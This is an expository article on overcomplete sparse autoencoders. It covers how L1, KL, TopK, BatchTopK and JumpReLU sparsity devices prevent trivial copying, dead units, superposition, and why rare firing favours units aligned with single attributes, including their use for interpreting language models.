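# Overcomplete sparse autoencoders and the specialisation of hidden units

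## Autoencoders, wide hidden layers and what is claimed about their units

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. It converts a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a small image, into a second list inside the network, then computes an approximation of the first list from the second. Researchers are interested in the second list rather than the rebuilt copy, because they reason that a network able to rebuild its inputs from that list has probably captured something about the structure of the data. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few entries of the second list may be active for any single input. This restriction allows the second list to be as long as the input or far longer. Researchers hope that each entry will then come to represent one attribute of the data, such as an edge at a certain angle in an image, or whether a text is legal prose.

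### What an autoencoder computes

The middle list is the network's hidden layer, and each of its elements is a unit. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. An encoder computes the hidden layer from the input, and a decoder computes the reconstruction from the hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and decoder together to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. Researchers often convert this error into explained variance, the share of the input's variation that the reconstruction captures. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a reconstruction no better than always outputting the average input.

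Designs vary, but the one that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) of the AI company Anthropic used in *Towards Monosemanticity* is a good model of recent practice. Their encoder subtracts a constant vector from the input, multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each unit and replaces every negative result by zero. A unit whose sum comes out negative is therefore completely silent. The decoder is simpler. Each unit has a fixed direction in the space of inputs, its dictionary vector, and the decoder adds up these vectors in proportion to the activations:

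x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here x is the input, x̂ the reconstruction, fᵢ(x) the activation of unit i, dᵢ its dictionary vector, m the number of units and b a constant vector. A unit's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its dictionary vector determines what it then adds to the reconstruction. The two can point in different directions, but Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced them to point the same way because they expected the direction that detects an attribute to also define it.

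For example, suppose that each input has two numbers, b is zero, and three units have the dictionary vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 4) equals 3 times the first vector plus 4 times the second, but it also equals 5 times the third. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. The first combination has two active units and the second has one, a count usually written L0. The sum of the absolute activations, or L1, is seven for the first and five for the second.

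The hidden layer in this example is overcomplete because it has three units for two input dimensions. A layer with fewer units than input dimensions is undercomplete, and one exactly as wide as the input is complete. The expansion factor is the number of units divided by the number of input dimensions, here 1.5. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, instead compared the number of code elements with the effective dimensionality of the input, which can be lower than the number of pixels if neighbouring pixels rise and fall together. By that measure, a layer with one unit per pixel may already be overcomplete.

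Undercomplete autoencoders are the easiest to justify. Ng's Stanford lecture notes, *Sparse autoencoder*, use the example of 10-by-10-pixel images and a hidden layer of 50 units, so the network must compress 100 numbers into 50. This would be very hard if the pixels were independent random values, but pixels in real images are correlated, and training can discover some of the correlations. The result is often close to that of principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising data along a few directions.

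An autoencoder whose hidden layer is as wide as its input no longer has to compress the data. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville explain in *Autoencoders*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning, that even a linear encoder and decoder can then copy the input without learning anything useful about the data. A wide autoencoder therefore needs some other restriction, and a sparse autoencoder uses a penalty on the activity of its hidden units.

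### Raw data and the activity of other networks

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders in two different ways. The older is to train them on raw data. Ng trained an autoencoder with 100 hidden units on 10-by-10 patches of natural images, and the units became edge detectors. This layer was complete, meaning it had as many units as each patch had pixels. Engineers had spent years designing the input features for image and speech recognisers by hand, and an autoencoder could learn replacements from unlabelled examples. The units served their purpose if the recogniser did well with them, whether or not anyone could describe what each one detected.

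The newer use is to train the autoencoder on the internal activity of another network. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it predicts the next word. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the list, or activity vector, at one chosen layer for each fragment of text, and train an autoencoder on these vectors. Bricken and colleagues did this with a very small language model, recording 8 billion activity vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their autoencoders had from 512 to 131,072 units, giving expansion factors from 1 to 256, and they studied one with 4,096 units most closely. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activity vectors contain 512 and 1,024 numbers respectively.

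In this second setting the autoencoder receives the language model's activity, not text. Its dictionary vectors are directions in the space of that activity, so to find out what a unit responds to, a researcher has to look up which texts the language model was processing when the unit fired. Because the autoencoder learns without any information about the language model's output, the researcher can also use that output to check the unit's description, which is not possible with photographs. The researcher alters the unit's activation, feeds the altered activity back into the model and sees whether the output changes as the description predicts.

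### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is one hidden element of the network under study, not a unit of the autoencoder. Some neurons can be understood by examining them individually, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated attributes. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A monosemantic neuron or unit responds to only one attribute.

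The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more attributes than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this by training a tiny network to store five attributes of unequal importance in two dimensions and varying how often the attributes occurred. When all five were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each attribute absent four times out of five, it stored four of them, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

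Packing attributes this way causes what Elhage and colleagues call interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one of them picks up about 0.31 of whatever its neighbour carries. Interference is less of a problem when attributes are rare, because two rare attributes seldom occur together. A cutoff at zero also helps. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse the case of two attributes stored in a single number. Every purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each attribute unexplained, while a readout with a cutoff at zero approaches perfect recovery as the attributes become rarer. Larger spaces also have far more room than the pentagon suggests, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions that are nearly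 at right angles grows exponentially with n.

If a layer of 512 neurons holds several thousand attributes, an autoencoder with 512 units cannot give each attribute its own unit. Older tools have the same limit. In its interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the research company Conjecture pointed out that many of the best-known methods for extracting attributes reduce dimensions, so they find at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. Under superposition, the hidden layer must be overcomplete, with at least one unit for every attribute.

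However, a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that this happens when a network stores its attributes at perfect right angles but in directions that are rotated relative to the neurons. A complete layer would be wide enough to separate the attributes in that case. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a network has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely attributes, A to D. Exactly one attribute is present at a time, and each calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although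 nothing is in superposition. Researchers also dispute how common polysemantic neurons are. The case for a very wide layer thus rests on the hypothesis that the network under study uses superposition, and polysemantic neurons are only indirect evidence for it.

### From visual cortex to language models

The method grew out of research on vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, proposed that cells in the visual cortex respond as they do because they represent natural images with little activity at any one time. Their 1997 paper took up the overcomplete case. Their technique, sparse coding, uses a weighted sum as the autoencoder does, but it has no trained encoder and must search for the best activations for each input, which is slow. From about 2007 Ranzato, Lee, Goodfellow, Le and others trained encoders to produce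 sparse activations directly, partly to build deep networks by stacking hidden layers. Bengio, Courville and Vincent reviewed this work in *Representation Learning* (2012). Interest revived with the superposition paper of September 2022. Conjecture responded with a report of experiments on artificial data, and the two language-model studies followed in 2023. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the method had been applied to models with billions of parameters. In this newer work the sparse elements are meant to explain the activity of neurons, whereas in the 1990s the neurons were themselves the sparse elements that explained the data, as a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) points out.

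### Three strengths of the claim

When researchers write that the units of a sparse autoencoder specialise, they may mean any of three things. The weakest is that each unit fires rarely. Anyone can check this by counting, and Ng includes it in the training objective, with a target such as 0.05 for each unit's average activation on a scale from 0 to 1. A low L0 doesn't guarantee it, because a layer could have few active units for every input and still contain one that is always active. A unit can also meet the condition without representing anything. Bricken and colleagues found that some units stopped firing altogether during training.

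A stronger claim is that the inputs that fire a unit share an attribute someone can describe. Bricken and colleagues ask that the description hold up on diverse data, including examples made up to test it. This leaves open whether the unit must fire on every input with that attribute. Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that fires on apostrophes and almost nothing else, but other units cover the apostrophes in words such as "I'll" and "don't". The description "apostrophes" correctly identifies what the unit responds to but overstates how much it covers. In the second use, a good description also doesn't show that the language model uses the attribute, as Shi and colleagues stress.

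The strongest claim is that the units match, one to one, the attributes that generated the data. Cunningham and colleagues state the idea formally. If every input is a sum of unknown vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, only a few of which are present in any one input, the autoencoder should learn a set of dictionary vectors such that every gⱼ is approximately equal to one of them. Such a match is usually called recovery, and the order of the units is arbitrary. Read literally, this condition is weaker than a one-to-one match because it allows extra units that match nothing. Conjecture's measure of success also ignores extra units, since it compares each true vector only with the most similar dictionary vector.

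Much of the literature uses the word "feature" for the unit, its dictionary vector and the attribute, which assumes that units match attributes before anyone has tested it. The test is straightforward on artificial data, because the experimenter chose the attributes. No list of attributes exists for photographs or language models. For photographs, the list would contain whatever gave rise to the images, while for a language model it would contain whatever the model represents.

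Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of an attribute: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last, partly because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. On that definition, a unit could exactly match a true attribute that nobody can describe, so the strongest claim does not guarantee the middle one. The apostrophe units suggest that the converse fails too. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are fundamentally composed of such attributes or whether the decomposition is only a convenient description after the fact. If it is only a description, there is no true set of attributes for the units to match, however rarely they fire and however well people can describe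 them.

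## Why a wide hidden layer need not copy its input

The simplest way for an autoencoder to copy its input is to use one hidden unit for each input number. Unit i has an encoder weight of 1 for the i-th input number and 0 for the others, and its dictionary vector has the same entries. The unit then outputs xᵢ, the decoder puts xᵢ back in position i, and the reconstruction error is zero for any input, including random noise. These weights work equally well for every dataset, so they contain no information about any particular one.

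The units in this example are linear and can output negative numbers. The encoder of Bricken and colleagues replaces these by zero, an operation written ReLU(z), and units of this kind are called rectified. One rectified unit can't pass on a number that is sometimes negative, but a pair of them can:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Two hidden units can copy one number if the first outputs the number when it is positive, the second outputs its size when it is negative, and the decoder subtracts the second output from the first. A layer of 2n such units copies n numbers perfectly. One unit of each pair is active unless its number is zero, so about n of the 2n units are active for each input.

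Training alone can produce a layer that copies its input through pairs of opposed units. Johnson and Corcoran (2013), in *Switched linear coding with rectified linear autoencoders*, trained six rectified units on a three-dimensional cloud of random points. The units formed three pairs with opposite directions, and half of them were active in any region of the input space. On images of handwritten digits, many of the main units were again negatives of each other. A layer can therefore have half its units inactive for every input and still have learned almost nothing. The pairs don't have to line up with the individual input numbers. For an input of n numbers, pairs along any n perpendicular axes give a perfect copy, so the reconstruction error is the same for all of them. To rule out copying, a sparsity device has to bring the number of active units well below n.

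### Penalties on activity

Ng used sigmoid units, whose output σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The curve is almost straight around its midpoint of 0.5, so a layer of sigmoid units can copy its input by keeping every activation close to 0.5 while the decoder magnifies the small differences. Ng's remedy is a penalty on each unit's average activation. If ρ̂ⱼ is the average for unit j over the training data and ρ is the target, the penalty for that unit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

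KL(ρ ‖ ρ̂ⱼ) = ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂ⱼ) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ⱼ))

The divergence is zero when the average equals the target and grows steeply as the average approaches 0 or 1. With a target of 0.05, a unit that averages 0.1 has a penalty of about 0.017, while a copying unit that averages 0.5 has a penalty of 0.05 ln 0.1 + 0.95 ln 1.9, or about 0.495. In a layer of 100 such copying units, the penalties total about 49.5. The training objective multiplies this total by a constant and adds it to the reconstruction error.

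However, the penalty depends only on each unit's average output. A unit that outputs 1 for one input in twenty and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.05, and so does a unit that outputs 0.05 for every input. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that penalties of this kind do not guarantee a sparse hidden layer for each input. A unit whose output stays near the target can still copy its input. With an encoder weight of 0.1 and a constant of −2.94, its activation moves only between about 0.045 and 0.055 as an input number varies between −1 and 1. The decoder can still recover the number to within about 5% by subtracting 0.05 and multiplying the remainder by about 210. All 100 units could do this while adding almost nothing to the divergence.

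Weight decay, a constant times the sum of all squared weights, discourages hovering. Ng includes it in the same objective as a general guard against overfitting. A decoder weight of 210 adds 44,100 to that sum, whereas a unit that swings between 0 and 1 can have the same effect on the output with a decoder weight of about 1. The divergence therefore makes selective firing likely only when combined with a limit on the weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added small weight penalties for a different reason, to make the results of repeated training more alike.

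Recent sparse autoencoders have mostly dropped the target. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, note that with a target of zero Ng's penalty becomes −ln(1 − ρ̂ⱼ), which is close to ρ̂ⱼ itself when activations are small. The result is nearly a flat charge on total activity. The L1 penalty applies that charge directly, input by input:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

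The constant λ sets how heavily the loss penalises activity relative to reconstruction error. In the earlier example, where the input (3, 4) had two perfect reconstructions, the loss is lower for the one with a single active unit, because its L1 norm is 5 rather than 7.

Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the layer sparser. Dividing a unit's encoder weights and constant by ten and multiplying its dictionary vector by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and the same inputs still activate the unit, but its contribution to the penalty falls by nine tenths. Repeating this for every unit brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore regard some control on the dictionary vectors as necessary whenever training uses L1. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every dictionary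 vector at one. A later alternative multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its dictionary vector, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe both remedies.

Fixing the lengths doesn't cure a second problem, which is that L1 makes activations too small. Take a single unit whose dictionary vector has length one, and an attribute present with strength g. If the unit outputs a, the loss is (g − a)² + λa, and the best choice is

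a = g − λ/2

With g = 1 and λ = 1, the unit outputs 0.5, although an output of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to illustrate the effect, known as shrinkage. Because shrinkage subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from each attribute's strength, weak attributes lose proportionally more than strong ones, and those weaker than λ/2 disappear from the hidden layer.

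In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) measured shrinkage in autoencoders for the six layers of Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activity vectors. They then froze the encoder, gave each unit an adjustable scale and retrained the decoder without the penalty. This reduced the squared error by about 9% and removed 24% of the damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activity. The remaining damage may have other causes, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues argue that rescaling can't undo everything, because a network trained with L1 may also have learned worse directions. Their gated autoencoder uses one computation to decide whether a unit is active and another to set its strength, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. It needed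 about half as many active units for a comparable reconstruction.

### Limits on the number of active units

Makhzani and Frey's own solution was to do without a penalty. Their encoder computes a value for every unit, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero before the decoder sees them. Gao and colleagues of OpenAI applied the method to language models up to the size of GPT-4, in the form

f(x) = TopK(W(x − b))

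where W is the matrix of encoder weights and b the constant vector that the decoder later adds back. The loss is the squared error alone. L0 is k by construction, and no charge on activity remains for the weights to dodge or for activations to shrink under. Gao and colleagues checked the second point by holding the set of active units fixed and searching for better activations. In autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the better activations were larger on average. In TopK autoencoders they were not.

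The reason width no longer permits copying is clearest with TopK. Once the k active units are chosen, the reconstruction can only be b plus a combination of their dictionary vectors, so it lies in a k-dimensional subspace shifted by b. A different choice of units gives a different subspace, and the autoencoder can output only points in one of these shifted subspaces. With 100 input numbers and k = 5, each has 5 dimensions out of 100. If 200 paired units are set up to copy 100 independent random numbers and only the five largest activations survive, the reconstruction captures little more than a quarter of the variance.

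A wider layer adds subspaces but does not give any of them more dimensions, because each input is still described by only five units. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five units from 100 and about 83 billion ways to choose five from 400, roughly 1,100 times as many. To reach a low error, training must place some of these subspaces close to the data, so the dictionary vectors have to reflect its regularities. Showing that each vector also stands for a single attribute requires a further argument about rare firing.

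The limit on active units becomes ineffective at two extremes. The first is when k approaches the number of values in the input, which makes reconstruction trivial again. Gao and colleagues observed this change on GPT-2 small, a language model whose activity vectors have 768 values. From about k = 256, and clearly at k = 512, their autoencoders developed many units that fired very often, a solution that resembles principal component analysis. The other extreme is unlimited width. With enough units, dictionary vectors can point in practically every direction, so a single active unit is enough to reconstruct any input. In two dimensions, 100 evenly spaced vectors leave an error of at most about 3% of the input's length. The number of vectors required grows exponentially with the dimension, so working autoencoders are far from this extreme, but Gao and colleagues mention it as a reason not to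 judge an autoencoder by sparsity and reconstruction alone.

TopK also activates the same number of units for every input, however complex. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by keeping the Bk largest activations across a training batch of B inputs. The average L0 is still k, but an individual input may have more or fewer active units. On GPT-2 small, some inputs activated a single unit and others more than 80. The inputs with the fewest active units were mostly the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. Since whether an activation is kept shouldn't depend on the other inputs in the batch, the method switches after training to a fixed threshold, equal to the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. The method remains in use, for instance in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

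A threshold can also be part of training from the start. A unit's weighted sum is often slightly positive on inputs that lack its attribute, and an ordinary rectified unit then fires when it should be silent. Lowering the unit's constant would prevent this, but it would also subtract the same amount from every correct activation. The JumpReLU function of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues avoids the subtraction:

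JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Each unit learns its own threshold θ, and the loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λL0, which penalises the number of active units regardless of their strength. Gradient training requires the slope of the loss with respect to θ, but for a single input, a small change in θ almost never changes the loss. Averaged over many inputs, the loss does change smoothly, because some inputs have sums just above the threshold. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues estimate the slope from the sums that fall in a narrow window around θ. The threshold then tends to settle where an activation that barely passes it reduces the squared error by about λ. Unlike with TopK, researchers cannot set L0 directly and have to try several values of λ to reach the sparsity they want.

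Unlike Ng's penalty, the later devices set no target for individual units, and a few units fire very often. In layers of about 131,000 units, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active units in their GPT-2 autoencoders fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens and tracked the token's position in the text. Among the ten most frequently active units, they often found two with almost exactly opposite dictionary vectors. Such a pair is a small-scale version of the copying solution. Gao and colleagues suspect that it results from a training failure in which one unit cancels the other's false activations.

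### Units that never fire

The opposite failure, in which a unit never fires, is far more common. If a rectified unit's weighted sum is negative on every input, its output is zero and stays zero under any small change to its weights. Training then cannot improve the unit, and it may never fire again. The same applies to a unit that never reaches the top k. Makhzani and Frey described that when k is small from the beginning, some units become attached to groups of training examples within the first few passes over the data. Later passes reinforce those units, and the rest are never adjusted. They instead started with k = 100 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training, so that every unit had a fair chance of being selected early on.

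Dead units can make a layer much narrower than its nominal width. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier autoencoder with 34 million units, of which only 12 million were alive, and without countermeasures up to 90% of the units in their own experiments died. Two changes made most of the difference. They began training with each unit's encoder weights parallel to its dictionary vector, and they gave dead units a task of their own. If e = x − x̂ is the error left by the active units, the 512 dead units with the largest values produce an approximation ê of that error, and the loss becomes

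‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. A unit counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing. The extra term raised the cost of training by about 10%, and in their largest autoencoder, with 16 million units, only 7% were dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) applies the same idea to autoencoder-like networks that span several layers of a language model. An older remedy, which Bricken and colleagues used, is to reset dead units to new starting weights from time to time.

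Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that such repairs treat a symptom. The L1 objective defines an ideal set of activations for each input. When many dictionary vectors are similar, a tiny change in the input can switch this ideal from one set of units to another, and a single-layer encoder can't follow such jumps. They tested this on artificial inputs of 256 numbers, built from 1,024 known vectors with 16 present at a time. With unrelated vectors, all the methods worked reasonably well. When the vectors shared a large common component, over 95% of TopK's units died at typical sparsity levels. With the paper's own loss, which adds a penalty on squared activations and adjusts the L1 penalty for each unit, about 41% died. TopK ran without its auxiliary term in this comparison, so the 95% is not a fair estimate of what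 happens in practice. The experiment does suggest that the number of dead units depends on how similar the underlying vectors are, and that more varied data would not solve the problem.

### Sparsity against accuracy

For a layer of a given width, fewer active units mean a worse reconstruction. How much worse depends a good deal on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the reconstruction from their 16-million-unit autoencoder. A common measure compares the resulting damage with the damage from deleting the activity altogether, and by that measure the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The second figure is more informative, because deleting the activity does so much harm that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

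Wider layers reduce the error at a fixed k, and larger language models need wider layers to reach the same error. The error also depends on how sparsity is enforced. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activity at least as accurately as TopK for the same average L0. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK did better than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma, BatchTopK also had a lower squared error than JumpReLU at every sparsity level they tried, but it disturbed the language model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the lowest level, k = 16.

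These comparisons rank the devices by how well they rebuild the input, not by how well they recover attributes. A rigid limit might help with recovering attributes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) suggest that TopK leaves training less room to find alternative solutions than the softer devices do, which would explain why it did best in their tests on artificial data.

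### Denoising and contractive autoencoders

Sparsity is not the only way to make copying unprofitable. A denoising autoencoder receives a corrupted input, such as x plus random noise, and training compares its output with the clean x. A layer that copies would reproduce the noise as well. With 100 input numbers and noise of variance 0.01 on each, its expected squared error is 1, and the only way to do better is to use the relations between the numbers to tell signal from noise. A contractive autoencoder keeps the clean input but adds a penalty on the sensitivity of the hidden layer:

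λ × the sum over all i and j of (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ)²

In a layer of n linear copying units, each unit has a derivative of 1 with respect to its own input, so the penalty is λn. Shrinking the encoder weights and enlarging the decoder weights would get around this penalty, just as it gets around L1. The versions that Arpit and colleagues studied prevent this by using the same weights for the encoder and decoder.

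Neither objective includes a sparsity term, yet both often produce hidden layers in which few units are active. Arpit and colleagues explain this through the constant that each unit adds to its weighted sum. If the inputs average zero, the average of the sum equals this constant. If lowering the constant reduces a penalty, and the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the opposing effect of the reconstruction error, each training step lowers the average sum. A unit whose output levels off at zero for low sums, as with ReLU or the sigmoid, then becomes inactive on more inputs. The proof assumes that the input values are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the reconstruction errors are normally distributed. Real data satisfy these assumptions only roughly, even after preprocessing.

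Arpit and colleagues tested the account with 1,000 hidden units on handwritten digits and small patches of colour photographs. With sigmoid units and weight vectors of fixed length, stronger regularisation steadily reduced the share of inputs on which the average unit was active. With rectified units, the strength of the contractive penalty made no difference, as their theory predicted. The derivative of a rectified unit's output with respect to its weighted sum is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, so with weight vectors of length one the penalty equals λ times L0. This quantity can't affect gradient training without a special estimate of its slope. JumpReLU autoencoders minimise the same quantity using such an estimate.

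Denoising made rectified units sparser. Arpit and colleagues attribute this to the random noise samples used in training, whose effect disappears from the formula when it is averaged over all possible noise. The number of dead units began to rise only when the average unit was active on about 5% of inputs. At that level, around 50 of 1,000 units are still active at a time, whereas Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small with 32 active units out of two million.

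## Why rare firing favours one unit per attribute

Low reconstruction error does not require units to match attributes. Suppose one attribute adds the vector (1, 0) to the input and another adds (0, 1). Any two dictionary vectors that don't lie on one line can rebuild every combination of these attributes exactly, if activations may be negative. Harpur (1997) made this point in a Cambridge thesis on sparse networks. The argument for specialised units therefore depends on the penalty on activity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes sparsity as breaking the symmetry between rotated solutions.

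### Aligned and rotated units

Let each attribute be present with probability p, independently of the other and always at strength 1. An aligned layer has the dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rotated layer has the same pair turned by 45 degrees, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Both reconstruct every input perfectly, so they differ only in their L1 cost:

| Attributes in the input | Aligned units | Rotated units |
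|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 1 | √2 |
| Both | 2 | √2 |

Exactly one attribute is present with probability 2p(1 − p), and both with probability p². The expected costs are

aligned: 2p(1 − p) + 2p² = 2p

rotated: √2(2p(1 − p) + p²) = √2(2p − p²)

At p = 0.05, the average penalty is 0.100 for the aligned layer and 0.138 for the rotated layer. The rotated layer has a lower penalty on inputs with both attributes, but inputs with exactly one, where the aligned layer's penalty is lower, are 38 times as common. As p rises, inputs with both attributes make up a larger share, and above p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59, the rotated layer has the lower average penalty.

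Harpur compares the L1 cost to the length of a journey. If every dictionary vector has length one, each activation is the distance travelled in that vector's direction, and the L1 cost is the length of the route from the origin to the input. Aligned units provide a direct route to each single attribute, while rotated units provide a direct route to the combination of attributes.

For a rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 45 degrees, the penalty is 2p(cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ). It rises from θ = 0 to a peak where tan θ = 1 − p, then falls, so it is lowest at one end of the range. At p = 0.05 the peak is at 43.5 degrees, so training that reduced the penalty in small steps would turn almost any rotated pair back into alignment.

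The threshold of 0.59 applies only to attributes with a fixed strength. Wu and Yu (2015), in *Local identifiability of l₁-minimization dictionary learning*, draw the strength of each attribute that is present from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the attributes are perpendicular, the aligned layer is then a local minimum of the loss for every p below 1. By their formula, the layer rotated by 45 degrees has 1.39 times the loss of the aligned one at p = 0.05 and 1.04 times at p = 0.9. The advantage of alignment shrinks as attributes become more frequent, but it disappears only at p = 1, when the inputs are distributed equally in every direction.

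Harpur also tested the idea on a two-unit network, using data made from two components that were usually close to zero. With an L1 penalty, the dictionary vectors ended up within 0.1 degrees of the true directions. As in sparse coding, however, the network's activations were found by search instead of being computed by a trained encoder.

### Attributes that occur together

If the attributes are not independent, the comparison depends on how often inputs contain both attributes and how often they contain exactly one. Rotated units have a lower sparsity penalty when joint inputs are more than 1/√2, or about 0.71, times as frequent as single ones. Suppose that 3% of inputs contain both attributes and 4% contain exactly one, divided equally between the two. Each attribute still occurs in 5% of inputs, so the aligned layer's penalty is still 0.100, but the rotated layer's is 0.099. Rarity is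 therefore not enough to favour alignment if the attributes tend to occur together.

In the first two datasets of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders et al., 2024), no attribute ever appeared alone. Every input combined one of the attributes x₁ and x₂ with one of y₁ and y₂. A tiny network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, and sparse autoencoders trained on the result mostly learned pairs such as x₁ with y₁. A commenter objected that pairs were the natural description of such data. The L1 penalty for two attributes of strength A is 2A when they have separate units and √2A when they share one, and the commenter noted that researchers expect an L1 penalty to find true attributes because of the same kind of reasoning. Anders and colleagues accepted the criticism of their first dataset, in which the two strengths were always equal. If two attributes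 always occur together in fixed proportions, nothing in the inputs distinguishes them from a single attribute.

One-way dependence causes a different problem. If A is "red" and B is "scarlet", B never occurs without A. Dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 give an L1 penalty of 1 for A alone and √2 for A with B, whereas units aligned with the attributes give 1 and 2. The first pair has the lower average penalty no matter how rare scarlet is. Its unit for red does not fire on scarlet inputs, a pattern researchers call absorption.

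### Units for combinations

A wider layer can keep both aligned units and add a third with the dictionary vector (1, 1)/√2. The sparsity penalty for a joint input then falls from 2 to √2, while the penalty for a single attribute stays at 1. The third unit therefore lowers the expected penalty if the attributes ever occur together, however rarely. For independent attributes at p = 0.05, the reduction is only about 0.0015 out of 0.100. If 3% of inputs contain both attributes, it is about 0.018.

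The third unit also lowers the sparsity penalty when the strengths are unequal. With strengths of 1 and 0.6, separate units give a penalty of 1.6. If the third unit covers the shared part, the penalty is 0.6√2 + 0.4, or about 1.25, even though two units are still active. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a more general proof that also allows for reconstruction error. Shrinkage leaves a small error along each active direction, and a spare unit pointing between two of them can reduce both errors at once. Turning the spare unit even slightly towards such a position lowers the total loss.

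A one-layer encoder can compute these activations. For attributes of strength 1, a suitable set is

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), f₃ = √2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two input numbers. Exactly one unit fires on each input that contains an attribute. The first unit no longer stands for the first attribute, however, but for the first without the second. A commenter worked out an encoder of this kind in response to Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*.

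Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a unit for "red triangle" in place of separate units for "red" and "triangle". With five colours and three shapes, eight units can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A wider layer of fifteen units, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time. It is sparser by both L0 (1 instead of 2) and L1 (√2 instead of 2), but it has no unit for red alone.

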